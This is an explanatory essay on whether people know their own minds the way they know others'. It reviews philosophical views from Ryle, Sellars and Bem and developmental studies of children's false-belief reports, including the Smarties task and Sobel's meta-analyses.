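# Do we know our own minds the way we know other people's?

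## The claim that we know our own minds as we know other people's

Philosophers and psychologists use "self-knowledge" to mean a person's knowledge of her own mental states, such as her beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. People ordinarily contrast it with knowledge of other people's minds. A woman who wonders whether her brother thinks the shop is still open has to infer it from what he does and says. If she wonders whether she thinks so herself, she seems to find the belief without observing or inferring anything. Descartes held that such knowledge could not be mistaken. Few philosophers go that far today, but according to the philosopher Peter Carruthers, nearly all still believe that people know at least some of their own thoughts with special authority, and in a way that nobody else could, even in principle.

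Some psychologists and philosophers think that we learn what we ourselves believe by the same kind of inference that tells us what other people believe, and that the feeling of looking directly inward is therefore misleading. Carruthers (2009) argues in *How we know our own minds* that people know their own attitudes by applying to themselves the capacity they use to understand others. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff had already called the apparent directness an illusion in 1994, partly because young children make striking mistakes about what they themselves believed a minute earlier. Nichols and Stich (2004) quote them as an example of this view in *Reading One's Own Mind*.

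### The terms of the dispute

In this literature, mindreading means attributing mental states such as beliefs and desires to someone, usually another person. Someone who sees a friend patting her pockets on the doorstep and thinks "she believes she has lost her keys" is mindreading. Metacognition means attributing mental states to oneself, including judging how sure one is or should be. A driver who realises ten minutes from home that she isn't certain she locked the door has made a metacognitive judgment.

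Many of the mental states we attribute to ourselves and others are propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, which are directed at a content. If a farmer hopes that it will rain on Saturday and the farmer's daughter, who is getting married that day, fears that it will, they have different attitudes toward the same content. Sensations such as itches and pains raise separate problems, and several writers who doubt that we have special access to our attitudes or motives accept that we have it to our sensations.

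Introspection is any reliable way of learning one's own mental states that differs in kind from the way one learns other people's. If someone asks which tune is running through your head, you can usually answer at once, but you have no comparable way of answering for the person beside you. Learning from a mirror that you are angry does not count, because anybody in the room could learn it that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), philosophers generally use the word only for learning about current or very recent mental states. They disagree about whether introspection must be direct, whether it must take effort, and whether it must detect a state that already existed.

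Theory-theory is the view that people use a body of knowledge about how minds work to infer mental states. For example, someone sees a neighbour take an umbrella, knows that people carry umbrellas when they expect rain, and concludes that the neighbour expects rain. Some theory-theorists place this knowledge in a specialised mental module, while others think it is a theory like any other, including scientific theories.

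Simulation theorists think that we understand others by using our own minds as a model of theirs. To guess how a colleague feels after missing a train by one minute, you imagine missing it yourself and attribute the resulting feeling to the colleague. On the most straightforward versions of this view, you must be able to tell what you feel in the imagined case, so knowledge of others depends on self-knowledge. Theory-theorists who extend their account to the self deny that self-knowledge has this priority. But a theory-theorist need not extend the account this way. Nichols and Stich accept theory-theory about other people's minds but reject it as an account of how we detect our own beliefs and desires.

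### Four claims in one

The claim that we know our own minds as we know other people's may mean that the two abilities develop at the same age, or that they use the same concepts, the same mechanism or the same evidence. These four claims are easy to confuse, and each inference from one to another needs its own argument.

A child may begin describing herself and other people in the same terms at the same age without applying the same concept to both. Suppose she starts saying "I'm hungry" and "he's hungry" in the same month, perhaps because her vocabulary has just grown. If she uses the first phrase for a feeling in her stomach and the second for people who reach for food, she has two concepts of hunger.

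We could apply the same concepts to ourselves and to other people through different mechanisms. A man with his eyes shut can feel that his own arm is raised, but he has to look to find out whether someone else's is. He applies the same concept of a raised arm in both cases, but he relies on his joints and muscles for one judgment and his eyes for the other. Belief might work the same way. "I believe the shop is open" and "he believes the shop is open" might ascribe the same sort of state, and the speaker might still have a special mechanism for detecting her own beliefs.

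The same mechanism can work on different evidence. Someone who keeps a locked diary reads it the same way she would read anyone else's, but only she has the key. She has privileged access to what she wrote, meaning access through information or a route that nobody else has, without any special faculty for reading diaries. Carruthers similarly proposes that one faculty interprets everybody, and that a person's inner speech and mental imagery give it extra material in her own case. This extra material may also make people's reports about themselves right more often than an informed observer's, so such an accuracy advantage does not prove that people introspect.

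If we also used the same evidence for ourselves as for other people, we would have to work out our own beliefs from our visible behaviour, our surroundings and what we remembered about ourselves. Nichols and Stich call this variant of theory-theory "the crazy version" and illustrate the problem with an old joke in which one behaviourist greets another with "You're fine. How am I?" They argue that a person can sit quite still, giving an onlooker no evidence, and say in detail what she is thinking about or how she has just solved a sum in her head. Her posture and memories don't contain enough to support her answer. Nichols and Stich doubt that anyone really holds this view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise finds no prominent account on which outward behaviour is our only guide to ourselves. The argument seems decisive against shared evidence, but it is much weaker against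 a shared mechanism, since a person sitting still may be talking to herself silently, and a mindreading faculty could interpret that.

These distinctions affect what an experiment can establish. If one mechanism lets us understand both our own minds and other people's, a child who lacks it should fail at both, and the two abilities should develop at about the same age. But improvements in memory or language could also make them develop together. A gap between the two abilities is hard to interpret too unless the experimenter has matched the evidence available for each, because the child may have had more evidence about her own mind.

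### Detecting and reasoning

Nichols and Stich draw a further distinction that applies to all four claims. They divide mindreading, of oneself or of others, into detecting and reasoning. Detecting is the capacity to attribute a current mental state to someone. Reasoning is the capacity to use information about a person's mental states to work out what she thought earlier, what she will want later, what she will do, or what her surroundings are like. In their example, you detect that a woman wants ice cream and that she thinks the corner shop is the nearest place to get it, and you then reason that she will go there.

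People can know what they want without knowing why they want it. A woman may be right that she wants ice cream but blame the heat, when in fact she wants it because she has just walked past a poster of a sundae. She could make this mistake about the cause of her desire even if she could detect the desire itself perfectly. So evidence that people misunderstand their own reasons does not by itself show that they have to infer their own beliefs and wants.

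The distinction also narrows the disagreement to how people detect their own mental states. Nichols and Stich accept that people reason about themselves with the same theory of mind they use on others, and they expect the same gaps in that theory to cause errors in both cases. They claim a separate mechanism only for detecting one's own states, while theory-theorists about the self hold that people detect these by inference too.

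### Ryle, Sellars and Bem

The modern form of the claim owes much to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked a doctrine of "twofold Privileged Access", according to which the mind is constantly and without error conscious of whatever it is doing, and can also introspect by turning a deliberate inner gaze on its own workings.

Ryle argued that the idea of an inner gaze conflicts with the limits of attention. A person who introspects her own reasoning would have to attend to the problem and to her reasoning about it at once. She can attend to only so many things together, so at some point she will be introspecting without being able to introspect that she is. If she still knows what she is doing, she knows it in some other way, and she may never have needed introspection at all. Ryle also rejected the idea that consciousness is free of error, because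 people deceive themselves about their motives and sincerely deny that they are irritated. This second argument has lost most of its force, because present-day defenders of privileged access rarely claim that it is infallible.

Ryle argued instead that we learn about our own minds by ordinary observation, helped by memory. A teacher learns that a pupil is lazy, ambitious and witty by following the pupil's work, noticing the excuses and comparing the results with those of others. Ryle thought it would make no important difference if the teacher were that pupil. She would hear more of the pupil's conversation, including the silent part, and all of the excuses, but would find it hard to be neutral. On this account, people have different data about themselves and about others but use the same methods in principle, and in some respects they find it easier to learn about others.

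It is easy to believe that we learn about our own long-term traits, such as laziness and wit, the way we learn about other people's. It is harder to believe this about passing thoughts. Ryle compared a speaker with a listener. Both keep track of how a sentence began and are prepared for what comes next, though the speaker does this much better, and he took the differences to be "differences of degree, not of kind". The comparison suits speech that both can hear. But only the thinker can use her silent soliloquy as evidence, and Ryle gave no worked-out account of how she becomes aware of it.

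Gilbert Ryle had denied that there are any hidden inner episodes to know about. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wanted to keep the episodes and explain how people could have learned to talk about them in public. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars told what he called a myth about prehistoric people who can talk only about public objects and about what their utterances mean and whether they are true. Jones, a genius among them, notices that his fellows behave intelligently even when they say nothing aloud. To explain this, he postulates inner episodes that resemble speech but involve no sound or hidden tongue, and he calls them thoughts. They have the same standing in his theory as molecules have in a physicist's theory of gases.

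Jones teaches the theory to the others. Tom can now watch Dick and conclude "Dick is thinking that p", where p stands for any statement, and Dick can use the same behaviour to conclude "I am thinking that p". Jones then trains Dick by applauding when he says "I am thinking that p" and his behaviour strongly supports it, and frowning when his behaviour does not. In time Dick gives reasonably reliable reports of his thoughts without observing his own behaviour.

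In the story, Dick's reports use the same concept that Tom uses, which both learned from a theory about outward behaviour, but Dick no longer draws his conclusion from that behaviour. Nichols and Stich credit Sellars with what seems to be the first proposal of theory-theory for both other minds and one's own. The credit is fair for concepts, but Sellars left the mechanism open. The applause might have made Dick very quick at an inference, or it might have attached the words "I am thinking" to some detector of his thoughts. Sellars accepted privileged access, as long as it was not taken to be invariable or infallible. His myth establishes only that our concepts of the mind could have had a public origin, and experiments are needed to find out whether children in fact acquire them this way.

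The social psychologist Daryl Bem turned the idea into a psychological hypothesis called self-perception theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites in a 1972 version. It holds that people learn their own attitudes largely as an observer would, from what they do and the circumstances they do it in. A man may know that he likes Thai food because he has noticed himself driving across town to get it. On this view, if he knows his own motives better than other people's, it is mainly because he has seen more of his own behaviour. Bem drew on a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith induced people to perform an action for either a small or a large reward. Those who received the small reward afterwards reported a more positive attitude to what they had done. Bem's explanation was that they inferred, as an onlooker would, that someone who does a thing for so little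 must like doing it.

Festinger instead proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when they have acted against their own attitude without good reason, and that they relieve it by changing the attitude. If he is right, the participants may have come to like the task a little more and then reported the new attitude correctly, perhaps by introspection. The finding therefore supports Bem only if his explanation is better than Festinger's.

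Psychologists looked for an experiment that would decide between dissonance theory and self-perception theory. One idea was to remind people of their original attitude. A dissonance theorist could expect the reminder to produce more attitude change, because it sharpens the conflict. A self-perception theorist could expect less, because Bem had limited the theory to cases where "internal cues are weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", and a reminder makes the internal cue clearer. Greenwald (1975) reviewed this research and judged that such tests could not settle the matter. Bem's proviso is part of the difficulty, because without an independent measure of how clear an internal cue is, nobody can predict when people should need to consult their behaviour. Bem also never explained how people read their internal cues when those cues are clear.

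## What young children say about their own past beliefs

Adults have had years of practice at describing themselves, which makes it hard to tell how they do it. Young children are only beginning to talk about beliefs, so psychologists can test whether they learn to report their own beliefs before, after, or at about the same time as other people's. Much of the case for theory-theory about the self rests on such experiments, and one of the best known uses a tube of sweets.

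### The unexpected contents task

It is hard to test whether a child understands belief, because most beliefs are true. If a boy says that his sister thinks the cat is in the tree, and the cat is in the tree, he may only be telling us about the cat. Saltmarsh (1995) points out in *Realism and Representation in Children's Early Conception of Mind* that a child shows she can tell beliefs from facts only when she attributes a false belief.

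In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. The children had to say where Maxi would look for it when he came back. According to Saltmarsh, 15% of the three-to-four-year-olds and 78% of the four-to-five-year-olds named the cupboard where he had left it. The younger children tended to choose the one where the chocolate now was.

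To test how children report their own beliefs, which Maxi's story doesn't do, the experimenter has to give the child a false belief and then correct it. The unexpected contents task does this with a familiar container. *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) describes the British version step by step, which uses a tube of Smarties, a brand of sugar-coated chocolates. The experimenter shows the child the closed tube and asks what is in it, and the child says "Smarties". The experimenter suggests having a look, takes off the top and tilts the tube. Pencils come out, and the child usually says so without prompting. The experimenter then puts the pencils back and closes the tube.

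The experimenter then asks two test questions. The self question is "When I first showed you this tube what did you think was in here?" The other is about a friend who has not looked inside, for example "What will Jon think is in here?" The correct answer to both is "Smarties". As a control, experimenters may also ask what is really in the tube now. A child who doesn't answer "pencils" has lost track of what happened, so her other answers mean little.

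According to Barreau and Morton, about 70% of three-year-olds answer the self question with "pencils", although they said "Smarties" less than ten seconds earlier. If they guessed between the two answers, they would be right about half the time, so something must be drawing them towards "pencils".

Two features of the procedure affect what we can conclude from this error. First, a child can answer the opening question just by thinking about the tube. When she says "Smarties" she shows that she believes there are Smarties inside, but she may not have noticed that she believes it. If she never formed the thought "I think there are Smarties in there", she has no such thought to remember a few seconds later and must work out what she believed. Second, the self question is about a belief she has given up, while the question about another person requires her to predict a belief that person has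 yet to form. A bad memory would therefore hurt her more on the self question.

### The studies of 1987 and 1988

Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, used the new task to defend the view that three-year-olds fail the Maxi task because they have no concept of a belief as something that represents the world and can be wrong. They tested this against the possibilities that the children forget essential facts, don't know what people normally expect, or misunderstand what the experimenter is asking.

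A child might get the Maxi question wrong because she doesn't realise that he expects his chocolate to stay where he put it. The Smarties tube rules out that explanation, because she knows what people expect to find in it, having just expected it herself. Even so, most of the children aged three to four answered wrongly about both their own earlier belief and another person's belief, while those aged four to five tended to answer correctly. Saltmarsh adds that the children did significantly better on the question about themselves.

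In 1988 Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a candy box that held pencils and asked two closely matched questions. They asked "What will Nicky think is in the box?" and then asked the child what she herself had thought was inside when she first saw the box, before they opened it. Sobel (2023) notes in *Growing out of your own mind* that the children found the self question harder, the reverse of the 1987 result. The wording probably does not explain the reversal, because children did better on the self question in 1987 even though its wording, which Sobel gives as "But what did you think was in here?", left them to work out which moment the experimenter meant.

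If children reliably found their own beliefs easier to report than other people's, that would suggest they have some access to their own beliefs that they lack to other people's. If they reliably found their own harder to report, that would support the philosopher Radu Bogdan (2015), who argues that children understand other minds before their own because self-understanding depends on abilities that develop later and independently. Two studies with opposite results support neither view, and later researchers have pooled many more studies to find out whether there is any difference.

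Gopnik and Astington also found that children who got one question right tended to get the other right. Nichols and Stich call this correlation significant but do not give its size, so it may be weak even though it is unlikely to be due to chance. Performance on both questions also improves between the ages of three and four, so in a mixed-age group the older children will tend to pass both and the younger ones to fail both, even if the two abilities are unrelated. The correlation is strong evidence of a shared ability only if it also holds among children of the same age.

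Gopnik and Astington checked whether the younger children had forgotten what happened. In a similar procedure, they asked what had been inside earlier, instead of what the children had believed. Even three-year-olds answered correctly, so they could evidently remember the past long enough to answer a question about it. But a child could remember where things were and forget what they had thought about them, so the control does not show that these children had a usable memory of the belief.

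### When the first belief was true

In *Against the Cartesian view of mind*, Wimmer and Hartl (1991) tested whether children could identify their own earlier expectation as a false belief. In the first experiment, children improved sharply between the ages of three and five. In that period, they also became much better at explaining what had caused their belief and at working out what another person would believe after seeing something misleading.

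Wimmer and Hartl's second experiment contains the most informative control of the three studies. In the standard task the child's first belief is false from the start, but in this version it was true. The child saw the closed container, said what she thought was in it, and looked inside to find that she was right. While she watched, the experimenter then replaced the usual contents with something else, closed the container, and asked what she had thought was inside at the beginning. Three-year-olds generally answered correctly, though the same children failed the standard task.

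The table shows how a child would answer the question about her own past belief, depending on how she understood it. It assumes that the container usually holds Smarties but turns out to hold pencils.

| How the child takes the question | Standard task (pencils all along) | Changed contents (Smarties first, then pencils) |
|---|---|---|
| What did you think was inside? | Smarties | Smarties |
| What is inside now? | pencils | pencils |
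| What was inside then? | pencils | Smarties |
| What three-year-olds usually say | pencils | Smarties |

In this experiment, the children with the changed contents answered about the earlier moment, even though they too had seen the pencils last. So three-year-olds can follow a question about the past, and seeing the pencils doesn't make them forget what came before. Nor do they hear "What did you think was in here?" as a roundabout way of asking what is in there now, because then they would have said "pencils" in both versions.

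The children's answers match the table's third reading exactly, which is how Wimmer and Hartl interpreted them. They suggested that a three-year-old takes a question about what she thought as a question about what was the case. This gives the right answer by luck when her belief was true, and the typical error when it was false. On this account the children do misunderstand the question in a way, but the misunderstanding comes from the concept of belief rather than the wording. Saltmarsh replicated the main result but disputes this reading, because children in her experiments also did better than usual when the belief in the changed-contents procedure was false.

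Wimmer and Hartl's experiment rules out general forgetfulness and an inability to think back past the surprise, but children may still forget a belief especially easily if they never saw what they believed was there. When the contents were changed, the child had seen real Smarties in the tube and could answer from her memory of them. In the standard task there were never any Smarties to remember, so she could rely only on her own expectation and whatever she recalled of having said "Smarties".

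In a third experiment, Wimmer and Hartl tested whether the children remembered their mistake but were too embarrassed to admit it. They sat each child beside a puppet of Kasperl, a character German television viewers knew for being silly and getting things wrong, and at the end asked what Kasperl had thought was in the box. The children had no reason to be embarrassed about Kasperl's mistake, but three-year-olds gave the realistic answer for him just as often as for themselves.

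Another result is harder to explain as a problem with the concept of belief. Barreau and Morton report that Wimmer and Hartl, and later Riggs and Robinson, found that children made the same error whether they were asked what they had thought was in the tube or what they had *said* was in it. A child should not need a theory of mind to repeat a word she spoke a few seconds ago. Barreau and Morton find the failure surprising because three-year-olds can recall events from much further back. It is one reason psychologists have kept looking for other explanations.

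In 1988, Wimmer and other colleagues proposed that children struggle with other people's false beliefs solely because they do not understand how beliefs arise from information. Wimmer and Hartl concluded that this cannot be the whole explanation. A child who has just held a false belief can know that she held it without working out how it arose, if she has some direct record of it, but she still fails to report it. Wimmer and Hartl also concluded that the results count against the Cartesian assumption that the mind is transparent to itself.

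The results count against the strong view that a person could hardly be wrong about what she thought ten seconds ago. They are weaker evidence against a modest belief in introspection. By the time the experimenter asks the child what she used to think, she no longer believes it, so her answer depends on memory or reconstruction. A three-year-old might detect each of her beliefs while she has it but not remember it afterwards.

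### Pretending, imagining and being hungry

Three-year-olds' error about Smarties might reflect a general difficulty recalling past mental states, rather than a specific difficulty with beliefs. Gopnik and Slaughter (1991), in *Young children's understanding of changes in their mental states*, tested this by putting children into one state, changing it and asking them to report the original. Four-year-olds could generally report all the states tested. Three-year-olds did extremely well with pretences, images and perceptions, but had great difficulty with beliefs. Their accuracy for desires and intentions was in between, though closer to their accuracy for beliefs.

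In one task that Nichols and Stich describe, the child pretended that an empty glass had orange juice in it. The experimenter turned the glass over, asked her to pretend that it now held hot chocolate, and then asked what she had first pretended was in it. Three-year-olds were right almost every time. In another task, the child closed her eyes and thought of a blue dog, then closed them again and thought of a red balloon. The experimenter asked which she had thought of first, and over 80% of three-year-olds answered correctly. That question included both options, so a child who guessed would have been right half the time. The pretence result is more impressive because the question in that task did not include the answer.

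Both tasks resemble the self question in that the child goes from one mental state to another and the experimenter asks about the earlier one. The image question contains the words "what did you think of", so three-year-olds can cope with a past-tense question about thinking. The main difference seems to be that a child can pretend one thing and then another without either being wrong, whereas the pencils show that her belief about the Smarties was false. Gopnik and Slaughter took the pattern as evidence that three-year-olds have difficulty understanding the nature of representation.

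The results for desire fit this explanation less easily. Gopnik and Slaughter visited a daycare centre just before snack time and asked children whether they were hungry. Children who said yes ate as much as they wanted, and the experimenter then asked whether they had been hungry before the snack. Among the three-year-olds, 30 to 40% said they had not. Hunger is neither true nor false, so these children were not failing to see that an earlier state had misrepresented the world. But they made a similar mistake by projecting their present state onto the past. The 60 to 70% success rate is also not far above what guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question.

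### How children explain what they know

Wimmer and Hartl had asked children where their false belief came from. Other psychologists asked children where their knowledge came from, since a child who knows something has made no mistake that she might want to hide. Gopnik and Peter Graf (1988) let children find out what was in a drawer by looking, by being told, or by working it out from a simple cue. Once it was clear that the child knew, they asked her how she knew. Four-year-olds tended to answer correctly and three-year-olds tended not to. Nichols and Stich mention that the younger children often said they had seen the object when someone had told them about it.

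Daniela O'Neill and Gopnik (1991) obtained a similar result when children learned what was hidden in a tunnel by seeing it, touching it or being told about it. According to Matsui et al. (2006), three-year-olds could say what the object was but generally failed to explain how they knew. In 1992 O'Neill and her colleagues asked children the matching question about another person. Again four-year-olds tended to succeed and three-year-olds tended to fail, making the same kinds of mistake as in the earlier study.

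Children therefore seem to learn where their own knowledge comes from at about the same age as they learn where other people's comes from. Nichols and Stich accept this but deny that it supports theory-theory about the self. To say how she came to know something, a child must reason about the cause of her knowledge, and the separate mechanism they propose only detects mental states. She could detect without error that she knows there is a spoon in the drawer but not realize that she knows it because her mother told her.

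### Gopnik and Meltzoff's parallel

In 1994 Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff brought these findings together with studies of how children understand other people. They sorted mental states by difficulty and gave the ages at which children succeed with each. They used "perception" to mean only whether someone can see an object. To test whether a child understands what other people see, the experimenter holds up a card with a rabbit on one side and a turtle on the other and asks the child which picture the person opposite can see.

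| Difficulty | State | Success for other people | Success for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Pretence | before 3 | before 3 |
| Easy | Imagination | before 3 | before 3 |
| Easy | Perception | before 3 | before 3 |
| Intermediate | Desire | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Difficult | Sources of belief | after 4 | after 4 |
| Difficult | False belief | after 4 | after 4 |

Gopnik and Meltzoff argued from this "extensive parallelism" that we know ourselves, as we know others, by using a theory. If a child uses one theory for everybody, any gap in it should affect her answers about herself as well as about others. A child who doesn't understand that beliefs can be false will misreport both Nicky's belief and her own, and once she understands this, she should begin to get both right. Gopnik and Meltzoff found it especially striking that desire comes between pretence and belief for self and others alike.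 This shared order makes the argument stronger than it would be with false belief alone. Better memory or language might explain why children start to pass both Smarties questions at about the same age, but such an explanation also has to account for why the three states come in the same order for self and others.

The match is less exact than it looks in the table. The age bands are wide, so a child could master her own pretences at two and other people's nine months later, and both would still count as "before 3". Most rows also pair studies by different researchers, who tested different children with different questions. Nichols and Stich object to the row for desire. Its evidence about other people comes from an experiment by John Flavell and colleagues, in which children watched a woman called Ellie taste a biscuit and look disgusted, and then said whether she thought it was yummy. That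 question is about Ellie's opinion of the biscuit. Nichols and Stich suggest that an experimenter could match the hunger task by asking a child who has just eaten her fill whether another child, who is only starting his snack, is hungry.

They also deny that the easy states, pretence and perception, favour either side. A built-in mechanism for detecting one's own states should let children report their own pretences and perceptions early. Theory-theorists expect children to succeed with their own states and other people's at about the same age, but have no explanation of why this happens before three. Since Nichols and Stich attribute the errors about sources to reasoning, the argument depends mostly on the row for false belief. For that row, Gopnik and Meltzoff can cite a study in which the same children answered matched questions about themselves and others, but the children did not find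 the two questions equally hard, in that study or in the one from 1987.

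## Whether children do equally well on their own and other people's beliefs

The studies of 1987 and 1988 disagreed about whether young children find the self question or the other question harder. Small studies can easily disagree by chance, so psychologists have pooled many of them in meta-analyses. The best known, *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001), combined 178 studies of false belief containing 591 conditions. Each condition was one group of children given one version of a task.

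### A null result with a loose end

When experimenters ask the self question, the object is nearly always a misleading container, and the child has always found out for herself that it is misleading. Wellman and colleagues therefore compared the 117 conditions about the child's own belief with only the 118 conditions about someone else's belief that resembled them in these respects. They found no reliable difference. If the two questions were equally hard, a gap as large as the one they observed would occur about 18% of the time. The younger children's scores on the two questions were almost identical, and most of their answers were wrong.

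Wellman and colleagues took this result as evidence against versions of simulation theory in which children understand themselves first and then use that understanding to understand others. But three-year-olds might have some special access to their own beliefs and still do no better on the self question, because that question also requires them to remember a belief they have given up.

The analysis also gave weak evidence that the gap between the questions changes with age, which statisticians call an interaction. The p-value was .07, just above the .05 cutoff Wellman and colleagues set for interactions, and they did not pursue the result. Sobel later calculated its size as f = 0.12, where 0.10 counts as small. He also noted that the analysis ignored the number of children in each condition, so a group of ten counted as much as a group of a hundred.

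### Sobel's three analyses

Sobel re-examined the interaction in 2023 using a larger set of studies. He read 756 papers and datasets and kept 91 that reported separate scores for the self question, the other question or both. They contained 244 conditions, in which the children's average age was between three and five. In some studies the experimenters had asked only one of the questions, so Sobel repeated the analysis on the 37 papers and datasets in which the same children had answered both. He then analysed 1,231 children whom his own laboratory had tested between 2001 and 2012, nearly all of them with a crayon box that held birthday candles.

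In all three analyses, younger three-year-olds did better on the question about their own beliefs, while older four-year-olds did better on the question about someone else's. The effect was small. In the analysis of 91 papers, age and question type together explained 28% of the variation between conditions, and adding their interaction raised this by about one percentage point.

The interaction between age and question does not seem to come from the order of the questions. Sobel's laboratory had always asked about the other person's belief first, so children may have changed their answer simply because a similar question followed. Young children who got the first question wrong would then get the question about their own belief right by accident, and older children who got the first question right would get the second wrong. But only about a third of the children changed their answer, and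 they were about as likely to do so after a right answer (36%) as after a wrong one (34%). In the analysis of children who answered both questions, 37 of the 70 conditions had asked about the child's own belief first, and Sobel found the same interaction in those conditions alone.

To find out why earlier researchers had missed the effect, he also drew random samples from the 1,231 children in the laboratory data. He drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes, each with equal numbers of three- and four-year-olds, and counted how often the interaction reached significance.

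| Children in each age group | Samples with a significant effect of age | Samples with a significant interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 83% | 11% |
| 60 | 99% | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 23% |
| 200 | 100% | 44% |

Even an experimenter who tested 200 children of each age would miss the interaction more often than not. The conditions in which children answered both questions had about 35 children on average. With samples that small, chance is enough to explain why the two founding studies conflict.

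The same data also suggest that the two abilities are related. Gopnik and Astington had found that children who passed one question tended to pass the other, but this may have been only because older children pass both. In Sobel's sample, 64% of the children who were right about the other person were also right about themselves, compared with 34% of those who were wrong about the other person. After controlling for age, the odds of being right about the other person were 2.7 times as high for children who were right about themselves as for those who were wrong.

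Sobel puts more weight on a version of this calculation in which he let the strength of the link vary with age. The link was then no longer significant, which he takes as a further sign that the two abilities develop separately. This seems to be a mistake, because the strength of the link showed no sign of varying with age (p = .86), and including an unneeded term for that variation can make the estimate of the link itself very imprecise. The simpler calculation is the better guide, and it suggests that performance on the questions depends on some common factor besides age. That factor could be a shared theory of mind, but it could also be language or the ability to set aside what one has just seen in the box.

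### The age at which the lines cross

Sobel's coefficients give a rough idea of when children stop doing better on the self question. He measured performance in logits. The logit of a success rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which is 0 when children are right half the time. His models fit one straight line to each question, so the gap between the lines depends on age as follows:

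gap = question-type coefficient − (interaction coefficient × age in months)

A positive gap means children do better on the self question. The lines cross where the gap is zero, so the crossing age is the first coefficient divided by the second. That is 2.91/0.06, or about 48 months, for the children who answered both questions, and 1.63/0.03, or about 54 months, for the children from Sobel's laboratory.

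These estimates are less precise than they look, because a printed 0.03 could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035. The last column of the table shows how much rounding alone could change each result.

| Analysis | Calculation | Crossing age in months | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 papers and datasets | 2.42/0.04 | 60 | 54 to 69 |
| 37 papers and datasets, same children asked both | 2.91/0.06 | 48 | 45 to 53 |
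| 1,231 children, one laboratory | 1.63/0.03 | 54 | 46 to 65 |

Sampling error adds more uncertainty. In the middle row, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction coefficient runs from 0.02 to 0.09.

The average scores from the laboratory narrow the range a little. The children averaged 51 months and were right 55% of the time about another person's belief and 52% about their own, a difference of about 0.12 logits. If the gap changes by about 0.03 logits a month, the two scores must have crossed about four months earlier, at around 47 months. An interaction coefficient of 0.0347 would round to 0.03 and give the same age. The two analyses in which every child answered both questions are therefore compatible with a crossing at about the fourth birthday. *Developmental Readiness in the Understanding of Own and Other's False Beliefs*, a training study of 78 children aged 41 to 47 months,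 fits this estimate, since those children found their own earlier beliefs easier than other people's.

The question-type coefficient is easy to misread because it is the gap the model predicts at an age of zero months, when no child can answer either question. Sobel takes its sign in the two meta-analyses to mean that children did better on the self question overall, but it has the same sign in the laboratory data, where they did slightly worse on that question. At 36 months, the youngest age in his data, the model for children who answered both questions predicts a gap of 2.91 − 0.06 × 36 = 0.75, which corresponds to roughly twice the odds of a right answer on the self question. An effect that is small across the whole age range can therefore still be noticeable at one end of it.

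### Turkish preschoolers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Western children. In *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding of their own representational change*, Saçkes, Işıtan and colleagues (2026) tested 493 children in north-western Turkey. In their first study, 316 children with an average age of 54 months found crayons in a well-known chocolate box. They were right 70% of the time when asked about their own earlier belief and 31% of the time when asked about another person's belief.

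Much of this gap came from children who heard two quite different questions. Turkish has a neutral verb for thinking, *düşünmek*, and another, *sanmak*, that means thinking something false. About half of the children heard *sanmak* in the question about their own belief, but in the question about another's belief they had to say how a toy that had been asleep would answer if someone asked it what was in the box. They scored 83% on the question about themselves and 24% on the one about the toy. When both questions used *sanmak*, the scores were 68% and 49%. When both used the neutral verb, they were 43% and 29%, a difference that just missed significance.

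The experimenters had also always asked the self question first, and only that question reminded the child of the time before the box was opened. Saçkes and colleagues removed both differences in a second study of 177 four- and five-year-olds. Children still did better on the self question, by 69% to 53%, and the gap was just as large among the four-year-olds alone. The whole group averaged 60 months, an age at which most of Sobel's estimates have children doing better on the other question. The crossover at about age four may therefore depend on the language children speak or how adults talk to them.

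Saçkes and colleagues suggest that Turkish grammar could explain the difference. Turkish speakers have to mark on the verb whether they witnessed an event or only inferred or heard about it, and this may train children to keep track of how they came to know things. *Evidentiality Source Monitoring and False Belief* reports that, among 100 three- and four-year-olds in Turkey and Britain, children who were better at tracking the source of their knowledge also understood false belief better, but only if they spoke Turkish. That finding concerns false-belief understanding in general, so it doesn't explain why Turkish children should do better on their own beliefs than on other people's. Saçkes and colleagues predict that children who have mastered the grammatical markers will do better on the question about their own belief but not on the one about another person's, but they have not yet tested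 this.

They also offer an explanation that has little to do with self-knowledge. The child and the experimenter both know that the newcomer will be wrong, so a Turkish child who hears the neutral verb may wonder why the experimenter didn't use *sanmak* and decide that the question must be about something else.

### Why the advantage might reverse

Sobel's pattern is hard to explain with either of the two simplest theories. If children had privileged access to their own beliefs and nothing else changed, the older ones should keep their advantage on the self question. If they applied one theory of mind to everybody, and the two questions were equally demanding in other ways, children of every age should do equally well on both. Sobel offers several explanations, all presented as speculation.

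The psychologist Paul Harris suggested in 2018 that people have privileged access only to beliefs they still think are right. Once they learn that a belief was false, they have to reconstruct it. A child might therefore know what she thinks now but be unable to say what she thought before she saw the candles.

Sobel also suggests that young three-year-olds don't yet see that the candles require them to change their view of the box, and that their own beliefs are more available to them than any inference about someone else. Older children, in his account, understand that they have changed their minds. A question about their own earlier belief now tests their memory, and they may find it easier to predict what a newcomer will think than to recall a belief they have discarded. His explanation is more convincing for older children than for younger ones. If a young three-year-old's first belief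 stayed available to her, she should usually report it, and most children of that age do not.

The memory question may be hard because of hindsight bias, the tendency, also common in adults, to believe after learning something that one knew it all along. In *Hindsight Bias and Developing Theories of Mind*, Bernstein, Atance and colleagues (2007) devised hindsight tasks for preschoolers and gave them to 144 children along with theory-of-mind tests. According to Sobel, children with more hindsight bias did worse on sets of false-belief tasks that included self questions, but the link was not significant for a set with questions only about other people. He adds that four-year-olds seem more prone to the bias than three- or five-year-olds, which would explain why children do worse on the self question at four, although those age differences were marginal or not significant.

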